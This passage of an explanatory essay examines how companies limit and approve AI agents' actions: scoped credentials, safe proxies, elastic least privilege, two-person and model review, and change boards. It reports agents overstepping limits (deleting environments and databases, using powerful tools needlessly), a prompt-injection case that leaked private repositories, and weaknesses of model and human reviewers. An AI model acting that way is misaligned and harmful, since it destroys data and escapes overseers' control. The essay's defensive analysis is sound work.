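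They then labelled every tool with the kind of access it used (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. On Qwen3.5-397B the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Much of this drop was only delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of tasks in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level reduced that share to 39.3%. Labels that instead gave irrelevant response times did not help any of the models.

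A low rate of unnecessary power use can also mean that a model gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe but not very useful to a company, since the model finished only 19.9% of tasks. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers used one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels but did not test it. Even so, a model that still uses unnecessary power in two out of five tasks when given both the instruction and the labels needs limits it cannot ignore.

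### Credentials for one task

One such limit is to issue a credential for a single task and let it expire. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa show how much access a coding assistant can do without. With one of GitHub's older, broad tokens, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. Security researchers have shown that an attacker could exploit the extra access by planting instructions in a public repository, which led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this.

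What a token allows matters more than how long it lasts, because expiry protects mainly against old credentials. If the token at PocketOS had expired when Crane finished with his domains, it would not have worked when the agent found it. But a one-hour limit does little against an agent that misuses a valid token, since the agent could make 400 deletions of nine seconds each in that time.

The company must also decide who issues the credentials. An agent that can obtain any token it asks for effectively has all of those tokens' permissions already. A separate program has to compare each request with the task, and somebody has to describe the task precisely enough for the program to tell whether the request fits it.

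### Small administrative interfaces

A company can also shrink the set of operations that exist for the agent to call. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book on secure systems, work through an example in which automation must send a new configuration file to a fleet of web servers. They compare several ways to let it in:

| How the automation delivers the file | Size of interface | Ease of audit | Can it express least privilege? | Ability to scale |
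|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full login over SSH | Large | Poor | Poor | Moderate |
| Software update system | Varies | Good | Varies | Moderate, but reusable |
| SSH key tied to one script | Small | Good | Good | Difficult |
| Custom receiver on the server | Small | Good | Good | Moderate |

The full login is the easiest option because it usually exists already. The automation signs in as the user that runs the web server, then writes the file and restarts the server. With the same access, it could shut the server down for good, run a different program in its place or read any data the server can read. A bug or anyone who stole the credential could take down every web server at once.

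Engineers can instead tie an SSH key to a short script that accepts a file, checks that it makes sense and restarts the server. Whoever holds that key can do nothing else with it. This also improves the log, since a record of the file the script received covers the whole event, while a record of a login session shows little about what somebody did in it. But each new kind of operation needs another script and key, which becomes awkward when there are many.

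A custom receiver is a small program that accepts the file over the network. It handles large numbers of operations better, but engineers must write and maintain it. Sending the file as a software update reuses existing safety checks but may be too slow for an urgent change, such as blocking a list of hostile addresses.

The choice between a full login and the small interface matters more for an agent than for a script. A script with a full login uses only the commands in its code, while an agent with the same login might use any command the login allows. With the small interface, the agent controls only what goes in the file and when to send it.

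A bad file can still break a server. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that something other than the delivery program should sign the file, so that an attacker who takes over delivery can't send their own. They also suggest that each server accept a file only with a permit from a central rate limiter. Engineers can test the limiter thoroughly. Because it is separate software, a bug in the delivery program is unlikely to affect it, and an agent's misjudgement would not affect it either.

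### Safe proxies and checks on each call

Safe proxies, which Google's engineers already use for most of their commands, apply the same idea to a whole set of operations. The proxy runs each command with its own credential, so an agent that works through it never receives that credential. Before running a command, the proxy can check the operation, its arguments, where the request came from and how many similar requests came before.

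For the add-on job, the invented company could set limits at several levels:

- *Tool*: the agent may list a tenant's tables and delete one, but may not send the database commands of its own.
- *Argument*: the tenant must be one of the 2,000 on the list.
- *Data*: the proxy refuses to delete a table if anyone has changed it in the past year or if other records link to it.

In the 1,400th tenant, the agent mistakenly deleted a table of old invoices. The tool and argument limits would have allowed this, since deleting a table in that tenant was part of the job. The data limit would have stopped it only if customer records linked to the invoices. The company could add a rule against deleting anything with invoice numbers, but only if it anticipated the need for one.

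A company that can write such rules may still need the agent, because recognising every leftover in 2,000 differently arranged tenants is much harder than recognising a few things that nobody should ever delete. The agent can identify the leftovers while fixed code checks for those few things.

A proxy protects only what the agent cannot reach by another route. If PocketOS had put one in front of Railway but left the token in the file, the agent could have used the token to bypass it. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service with predefined tools and short-lived tokens, which leaves no token on the user's disk. An agent can still do damage by calling a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

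### Elastic least privilege

Proxies and task credentials follow a policy set beforehand, but an agent's needs can change during a job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, under which an agent's access can grow and then shrink. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each addition is a lease that expires and uses units from a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how many units each lease uses, so it can choose a route that needs fewer or return access early. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces these rules whatever the model does.

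Some combinations are forbidden at any price. The main one comes from a rule that Meta published in 2025: no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The price rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where w is the power of each lease (in their example 1 for reading and 3 for writing) and Σ means that the terms for all current leases are added up. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three elements s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the last element outright, even if the agent has since given up the access that brought in the others, because it may still remember what it read.

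In the worked example, the agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. It has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and must now repair some public code. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access also lets the agent change things outside, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 once h has risen slightly. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and returns its access, using 93 units in total. If it had asked for both kinds of access for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

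A planted instruction then tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, the remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth, so the issuer refers the request to the owner. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. The agent can't publish the code at any point, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

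These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to illustrate the design. They have not built the system or tested it with a model. The experiments with labelled tools are relevant to one part of the design, the visible prices, and suggest that prices alone would mostly delay an agent's use of power. The researchers attribute the guarantees to the issuer. Those guarantees hold only if everything the agent can do goes through the issuer, which was not the case at PocketOS.

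The budget would also do little against a fast mistake. The researchers suggest a power of 9 for administrative access, so nine seconds of it uses 1.35 of the budget's 600 units, before multipliers. They acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds access, not how much harm it does. They propose forbidding irreversible operations or requiring approval for each use, and their example forbids deleting repositories altogether.

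### Whether narrow access defeats open-ended work

The main objection to all these limits is that nobody may be able to predict what an agent will need, a difficulty NIST raised. If an agent investigating an outage must ask for access to each log, a person has to answer each request, and people tire of answering. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. The agent could then end up with wide access anyway, and people would have the extra work of approving it.

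The experiments give some reason to doubt that restraint greatly reduces task completion. With both the instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B finished 90.4% of tasks, down from 96.0%. The instruction alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 19.9% to 32.0%, apparently because it suggested trying again. But every task in the test could be done with an ordinary tool. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues did not test the tasks the objection concerns, where the agent lacks a permission it needs.

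An engineer can't predict everything an agent will need to read during an outage. This is a convincing argument against a short, fixed list of permissions, but a much weaker one for standing permission to do things that nobody can undo. The engineer can say beforehand that deleting databases, granting permissions and publishing private data need separate treatment. An agent could then have fairly wide access to read data and make reversible changes, and very narrow access to everything else. Wide read access is still a risk, since an agent that can read every tenant's records can also leak them.

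The add-on job is hard even with this division, because the job itself is to delete tables. At the rates in the worked example, an agent that leased write access to one tenant a minute would use up its budget after a few dozen tenants, since the system would treat the burst of requests much as it treats an attack. The owner could raise the budget to cover all 2,000 tenants, but then the budget would no longer stop an agent that was deleting the wrong tables in 200 of them. If the company required approval for each deletion, someone would have to make at least 2,000 decisions.

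## Approval by a second person or a second model

A company can have a person or a second model approve each risky action before the agent takes it. The practice is much older than AI agents. It works only if the approver notices what the requester missed or hid.

### From two keys to dual authorization

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. One of them, *separation of privilege*, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes, and a nuclear weapon may fire only if two people give the correct command. For computing, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a file that changes only if two users agree. They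 also allowed separate programs to hold the keys.

Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, took a related idea from accounting, *separation of duty*. A company splits a transaction into parts and gives them to different people. When it buys goods, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorizes payment. An employee who orders from a fake supplier then needs a colleague in the warehouse to record goods that never came. The warehouse worker can expose the fraud because she can see whether the goods are there, unlike an approver who only reads the buyer's form. The arrangement still fails if the employees collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested picking them at random.

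NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's catalogue of safeguards, calls approval by two people *dual authorization*. Under *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, two authorized individuals must approve each privileged command that the organisation has chosen to protect this way. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* applies the same rule to system changes, and adds that both individuals must have the expertise to tell whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and that both are accountable for it. Both entries suggest rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A model might have the expertise, but nobody can discipline or dismiss it, so a company that counts a model as one of the two individuals is not meeting this control.

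### How Google asks for approval

Google's multi-party authorization requires a colleague to approve an engineer's request for temporary access and the business reason for it. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency, according to Google Cloud.

Software can check part of the reason given for access. Barrett and colleagues recommend that engineers give a ticket or case number instead of free text. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that the case exists and that this customer opened it, which leaves the approver with the questions that need judgement.

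A second approver makes an attack harder, because someone who has stolen one account must steal another or write a request that fools a colleague. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the approvers usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requester also confirm on a hardened phone. This protects against compromised computers but not against a dishonest requester, who would confirm the request anyway.

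An approver can authorize a single command or broad access, such as membership of a group that administers a service. Broad approval is useful in emergencies that no existing tool covers. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of single commands where possible, because the approver can be much more confident about what she is authorizing. Google's safe proxies let harmless commands run without approval but require it for commands that delete data or shut down a service.

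The difference between approving access and approving a specific action matters more with an agent. An engineer who asks for a day's access usually has a plan her colleague can ask about, but an agent may not have chosen its next command yet. A reviewer who gives it write access to tenant 12 for an hour approves whatever it decides to do in that hour. If the agent instead requests approval to delete one named table in tenant 12, the reviewer can look at the table first.

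### What two people can authorize together

Two-person approval assumes that two people can jointly authorize what neither may do alone. Suppose two employees of the invented company, Ana and Ben, approve the removal of the add-on from 2,000 tenants. Each may open only one tenant at a time, so combining their permissions gives them authority over just two of the 2,000.

Ana and Ben can authorize the job together only if a company rule gives that power to pairs of employees in their positions. Their agreement alone is not enough, just as two people cannot sign a company's cheques together unless the company has told its bank that they may.

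The rule must also require two separate judgements. Suppose Ana tells the agent to start the job, the agent asks for approval, and Ana gives it. The log shows a request from one identity and an approval from another, but only Ana has decided anything. A system that only checks that the two identities differ would accept this approval. The system should trace the request back to the person who gave the instruction and require someone else to approve it.

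Even a proper joint approval covers only what the two people could know when they gave it. Ana and Ben have approved the job, but neither has judged whether the invoices table in the 1,400th tenant should be deleted.

### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss a given kind of fault with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *q*². At *q* = 0.1, one reviewer lets through 100 of 1,000 faulty requests, and two let through 10.

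Reviewers' errors are rarely independent. Two engineers may have had the same training, read the same misleading summary or believed the same outdated document. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss is then:

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

The added term is the covariance of the two errors. Each error either happens or doesn't, so its variance is *q*(1 − *q*), and the covariance is ρ times that. For *q* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The two reviewers therefore let through 55 of the 1,000 faulty requests, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. If one reviewer misses a fault, the other has a 55% chance of missing it too.

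The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If each expects the other to do the checking and *q* rises to 0.3, then at the same correlation 19.5% of faults get past both, more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss.

For the invoices in the 1,400th tenant, *q* is 1 for anyone who approves the job before it starts, so ten more approvers at that stage would not have helped.

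### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows how an agent can avoid a two-person rule. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can act on its own for the engineer using it. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a *Financial Times* article, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers use to explore their AWS costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

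According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, which summarises the same report, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. But it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made these wider than expected. In a *Financial Times* quote repeated by The Stack, a senior employee described two recent outages connected with AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

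Amazon disputes much of this. In its published reply, it blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

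The *Financial Times* relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is easy to verify. The accounts differ less than they seem to, since both include a role with too much access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. If it did, the role's access made the deletion possible, but the agent still decided to carry it out. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon's argument doesn't show that one would have chosen to.

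If The Verge's summary is right, the approval rule covered Kiro's normal way of making changes but not everything its operator's role allowed. The system that carries out a deletion has to check for the second approval itself, no matter whose identity the request uses.

The safeguards Amazon added included "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack observes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. It is also unclear whether the peer reviews only the access or also the actions taken with it. A colleague who had only approved an engineer's access for the afternoon might not have known about an agent's later decision to delete the environment, whereas one asked to approve the deletion itself would have had the chance to object.

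### Whether a model can be the second party

Human approvers are slow, so companies may want another model to do the reviewing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that this gives weaker protection than a second person. They think multi-party authorization works when reviewers bring different context and make mostly unrelated errors. Models trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same planted instruction may deceive both. They recommend options more independent of the agent: human review, hardware-enforced limits, or mathematical proofs about what the system can do. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security testing or oversight tools, but others have tested their argument about shared errors.

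Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and asked models to review them. In an early round, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap year rule, and Claude found all five every time. In a later round, each bug broke a convention that a reader could not infer from the code alone. Four models reviewed each function five times. One function ignored a medical coding rule that certain codes can't be the main diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed it. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught that bug, and it did so in all five reviews. Claude defended the swapped values as the official ones.

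The experiment is tiny, Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis, and two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models. Still, the results suggest that a second model helps when it knows a rule the first doesn't. Gemini could correct the others on fuel because it apparently knew such a rule, but none of the models could correct the rest on diagnoses. Reviewers are likely to fail in the same way on a company's private rules, such as how long it must keep each customer's invoices, unless someone gives them the rules.

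Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a much larger experiment at Amazon. They gave ten models programming requests from real open-source projects and checked the results with hidden tests that the projects' developers had written. From each model's work, they took 109 wrong implementations that the model had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them. The reviewers could run the code and write tests.

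None of the reviewers was reliable. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The table shows the most and least lenient reviewers in each group. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs told apart |
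|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more wrong work than the others mainly because it rejected more work overall, whether correct or not. If the add-on job had 20 wrong deletions among 2,000 and these rates carried over, GPT-6 Astra would let through 8 wrong deletions and hold up 1,156 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would let through 15 wrong deletions and hold up 154 correct ones.

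Several models also accepted their own wrong implementations more often than those of other models. The three OpenAI models accepted between 68% and 82% of their own, but only between 37% and 52% of the others'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore helps somewhat, but a 75% miss rate is still very high.

The experiment's design limits what it implies for approvals. It used wrong implementations that their authors had already declared finished, so the faults were harder to catch than average. The miss rates are closer to the 55% in the example above, the chance that a second reviewer misses what the first has missed, than to the 10%. That conditional rate is still the relevant one for a company that adds a reviewer to catch what its agent overlooks.

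The reviewers also had little to go on beyond the code and the tests they could write for it. Cuadron and Gupta restrict their conclusion to reviewers with this information, and another of their experiments shows that outside information can help. They gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. On their own, the agents completed 51% of chains on average. When they received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work, they completed 59%. In trials on two models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message.

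A second model is therefore more useful if it has evidence that the agent lacked. In the add-on job, it could receive the company's rules on keeping records, a list of the tables each customer has opened this year and the result of a trial deletion on a copy. Its position would then be more like that of Clark and Wilson's warehouse worker. Nobody has shown that this makes a model good enough to approve deletions alone. These reviewers had to decide whether a program was correct, which may be harder than deciding whether a table contains invoices.

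### Requiring a reviewer to show evidence

A company can also limit what a poor reviewer can do. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had one model choose among seven options and a second model review the choice. The choice first had to respect a limit that protected one group, then be the best remaining option for everyone. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under an *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly recorded how the original choice broke the limit and named a replacement that did not. Ordinary code checked the record against the data.

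Ali tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, as reviewers. In 96 tasks where the original choice was correct, each reviewer replaced 85 of those choices with worse ones under broad override. The gate blocked all of these replacements. When the original choice broke the limit, the gate led to the best option as often as broad override did.

The gate also blocked useful changes. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, some original choices respected the limits but were not the best available. In these cases, broad override produced the best option more often than the gate did, by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. Ali also tried simply telling the reviewers that they could keep the original choice. In that test, Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral replaced all 48.

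The gate partly solves the problem of strict reviewers, which reject good work without a sound reason. It doesn't help with lenient reviewers, because it can't supply evidence they failed to find. It also needs a rule that code can check. The two models were small and each task had only seven options, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

In the add-on job, a reviewing model could search an oddly named table and find what look like invoice numbers. Ordinary code could then check them against the invoices the customer has issued. A match would block the deletion without anyone having to trust the model's opinion.

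Requiring evidence before a reviewer may block anything would make deletion the default. That rule suits choices that someone can correct later. But deleting a table by mistake may lose the customer's invoices for good, which is worse than the clutter left by keeping a table unnecessarily. For irreversible actions, the company should ask the agent for evidence that the table belongs to the add-on, and keep the table if the evidence is insufficient.

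### How often people approve

If models are weak reviewers, the alternative is to ask people, who approve most agent requests. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for its coding agent, Claude Code, but that rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who refuses 70 requests at random has the same 93% approval rate as a cautious user who refuses all 20 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The first user approves about 19 of the harmful requests, and the second approves none.

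The important measure is how many harmful requests people approve, and the evidence on this is discouraging. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, cites research in which people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. It also cites a survey by Michael and Roesner comparing five commercial agents, whose users often had to choose between a burdensome stream of manual approvals and automated decisions by a model they could barely inspect or control.

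People also skip checks they know are worthwhile. TechTarget reports a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Although 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project.

Fatigue is a likely reason. If approving a deletion takes 30 seconds, approving 2,000 takes nearly 17 hours. After a few hundred harmless requests, an approver has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and is unlikely to read the 1,400th as closely as the first. Gekker and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people spend more of their time authorizing actions they did not start.

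### Making it possible to refuse

An approver may also see the problem and still say yes. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who gets a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over her desk. They advise companies to make sure people can say no before building an approval system, because the system is of little value otherwise. One remedy is to let the engineer approve the request and then refer it to a security team, and another is to have independent auditors examine all approvals of a certain kind, or a sample of them. Referral after approval does little for a deletion that nobody can undo, so such a request should go to the security team first.

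Approvers face pressure to grant an agent's requests because a refusal may stop a job that a manager wants finished, and they may have to explain the delay. Companies can reduce this pressure by making refusals less disruptive. If the agent can set a disputed tenant aside and continue with the others, a refusal delays one tenant instead of 2,000.

The approver also needs to understand the request quickly. Gekker and colleagues propose a short summary with the details underneath, a display that draws attention to the riskiest part, and a way to check the summary against the raw data. That check is important when the agent writes the summary, because an agent that has mistaken invoices for leftovers will probably describe them as leftovers. The approver should see the table's name, a few of its rows and the date of its last change, taken directly from the database.

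Gekker and colleagues also suggest letting an agent act provisionally and undoing the action if a person later refuses it. The agent could hide the add-on's tables from customers and delete them only after approval. Approvers could then take their time, and a customer who noticed a missing table might complain before it was deleted. This works only if someone can reverse the action and no later steps build on it before the approver decides.

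Reducing the number of requests people have to review would help most. The invented company could let fixed code approve tables that exactly match the add-on's original design and that nobody has used for a year. If this covered 1,900 of the 2,000 tenants, people could spend ten minutes on each of the 100 unusual cases in about the time they would have taken to rush through all 2,000.

The company can test its approvers by planting harmful requests among the real ones and blocking the planted requests from running. Suppose two approvers each see the same 100 planted requests, each approves 30, and 20 of these are the same. Then *q* is 0.3, and the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.52. The second approver would reduce the misses from 30% to 20%, rather than to the 9% expected if their errors were independent.

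## Change advisory boards and approval in advance

Someone who approves a single deletion usually doesn't know what else the company is changing that day. Many companies have a *change advisory board* to consider changes alongside each other. This group reviews proposed changes to live systems before anyone makes them. Its members often come from operations, security, customer support and the departments that depend on the systems. They discuss what each change could break, when it should happen and how to undo it.

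### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Boards review only some changes. ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three kinds, each with its own approver.

| Kind of change | When it applies | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, low-risk work with a set procedure | Someone approves the procedure once, and later uses need no new approval |
| Normal | Other work that can wait for an assessment | A designated change authority, with a board's advice if the impact could be high |
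| Emergency | Work that must happen at once, such as ending a major outage | Usually a manager on call or a small emergency board |

Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives replacing a failing router with an identical working one as an example of a standard change. Many companies let the change advisory board decide on normal changes, although its name suggests it only advises. Metro State University's *Change Enablement*, a process based on ITIL 4, assigns the decision to the change authority. It adds that ITIL 4 encourages organisations to distribute such decisions, for example to peer reviewers or automated tests.

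NIST's catalogue of safeguards also covers change approval, in a control named CM-3. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change it will control. It must review each proposed change of those types with explicit attention to security and privacy, approve or reject it, and document the decision. It must also keep records of the changes, monitor the process, and name a body, such as a change advisory board, to coordinate it. CM-3 does not specify whether an agent that deletes tables in 2,000 tenants is making one change or several thousand.

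### What surveys show about outside approval

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used its surveys from 2014 to 2017. *Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the results for four arrangements:

- a manager or board outside the team approves every production change: lower performance
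- only high-risk changes need approval: no significant relationship
- colleagues review one another's changes: higher performance
- nobody has to approve changes: higher performance

Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's finding that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that cause a failure (the change fail rate).

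DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It again found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. It attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to release work in larger, riskier batches. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

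These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. DORA measured performance by how often teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly teams restore service and how often changes fail. Waiting for a board lengthens the second of these, so part of the relationship is built into the measure. DORA also recruited its respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and surveyed them only once. A company with fragile systems may have set up a board because its changes kept failing. If so, an average failure rate could be a sign that the board is helping. DORA checked for the influence of industry and company size, but those checks can't establish whether the board or the failures came first.

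The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected a single one. The FCA questioned whether such boards provide much assurance.

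A board can approve most changes and still be effective. Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, so even a board that foresaw every incident would have approved the great majority of major changes. Teams may also withdraw or repair weak proposals because they know a board will read them. But the FCA found no evidence that boards were catching bad changes. Emergency changes typically get less review beforehand, yet only 1.5% of them caused incidents. The FCA speculated that this is because people are more alert to risk in an emergency.

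AI makes slow approval a bigger problem. Google Cloud (2025), summarising that year's DORA survey, reports that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery. DORA's explanation is that AI lets teams make more changes, which causes instability where testing and other controls are weak. A board that already struggles to read each proposal will not cope with several times as many.

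### Amazon's reported senior sign-off

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns companies against responding to failures by adding more approvals. Amazon reportedly added one in March 2026, after some customers could not check out or see prices on its shopping site and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wanted more safeguards on how engineers use AI. Under one of them, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

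Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and someone removed the reference before the meeting.

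Amazon may still have tightened its approvals in another way. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes a document in which Treadwell announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. Both accounts could be accurate if the temporary practices applied to any change in those systems, whether or not it involved AI.

Senior sign-off might have prevented the wiki mistake, but only if the junior engineer had mentioned where the advice came from and the senior engineer had known that the page was out of date. The reported rule would also have selected changes for review by the author's rank and use of AI, which are poor guides to how much damage a change could do. It would have required a signature for a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling fix but not for a senior engineer's change to the checkout system. Amazon's diagnosis, that a mistake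 spread too far, suggests limiting the reach of changes no matter who makes them.

### Conflicts between changes

DORA argues against having change advisory boards check the details of each change. It still sees a vital role for these boards in helping teams coordinate and in weighing speed against business risk.

The best reason to have a board is to coordinate changes across teams. Suppose the invented company's billing team plans to copy every tenant's invoices to a new database in the same week that the agent removes the add-on. Each change is safe alone, and a careful reviewer on each team approves it. But once the billing team has finished with a tenant, nobody uses the old invoice tables, and the agent may mistake them for leftovers and delete them. Customers may still need those tables for their records, and only someone who knows about both projects is likely to see the danger.

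Forty changes in a week form 780 possible pairs, and a reviewer who knows one team's work sees few of them. A board can reduce conflicts without examining each pair by keeping a shared schedule, picking out changes that touch the same data and postponing one of them. It can also raise matters that no code review would cover, such as whether the company should warn customers first or wait until their accountants have closed the year.

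This argument has limits. If AI quadruples the number of changes to 160, the number of pairs to compare rises more than sixteenfold, to 12,720. Software can compare that many entries, but only if teams accurately describe what each change will touch. For the agent's job, the schedule would list "remove add-on from 2,000 tenants". The board could see the overlap with the billing project and delay the agent by a week, but it could not see a conflict that arises only because the agent picks a particular table during the run. Catching that conflict requires a check just before the agent acts.

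### Whether an agent's job can be a standard change

Standard changes spare companies most of this effort, so it matters whether an agent's job can qualify as one. ServiceNow's *Change types*, documentation for a product many companies use to manage changes, describes a standard change as a low-risk, relatively common change that follows a specified procedure with repeatable steps and has a proven history of success.

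On a strict reading, an AI agent's job can't qualify for approval in advance. An approver can pre-approve router replacements because she knows what the technician will do each time. With an agent's job, she would be approving only a goal, and the next run could pursue it in a way she would have refused.

A company can approve limits instead of steps. Even a router replacement leaves the technician some choices, such as the order in which she reconnects the cables, and this is acceptable because none of them matters much. DORA gives the example of software that blocks any developer's change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. Similarly, a company could let an agent restart any of 100 interchangeable servers, provided that it restarts one at a time and waits until that server is working again before restarting another, so that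 the other 99 keep running.

The reply is right only if the approver is willing to accept every action the agent could take within its limits, including the worst. This condition is demanding because it isn't enough that the agent will probably choose a good action. Software outside the agent also has to enforce the limits, since the agent could otherwise exceed them by mistake.

The restart job meets this condition, but the rule "Delete only tables that belong to the add-on" does not, because the company relies on the agent to decide which tables belong to the add-on. Fixed code can't enforce that rule without also determining which tables belong.

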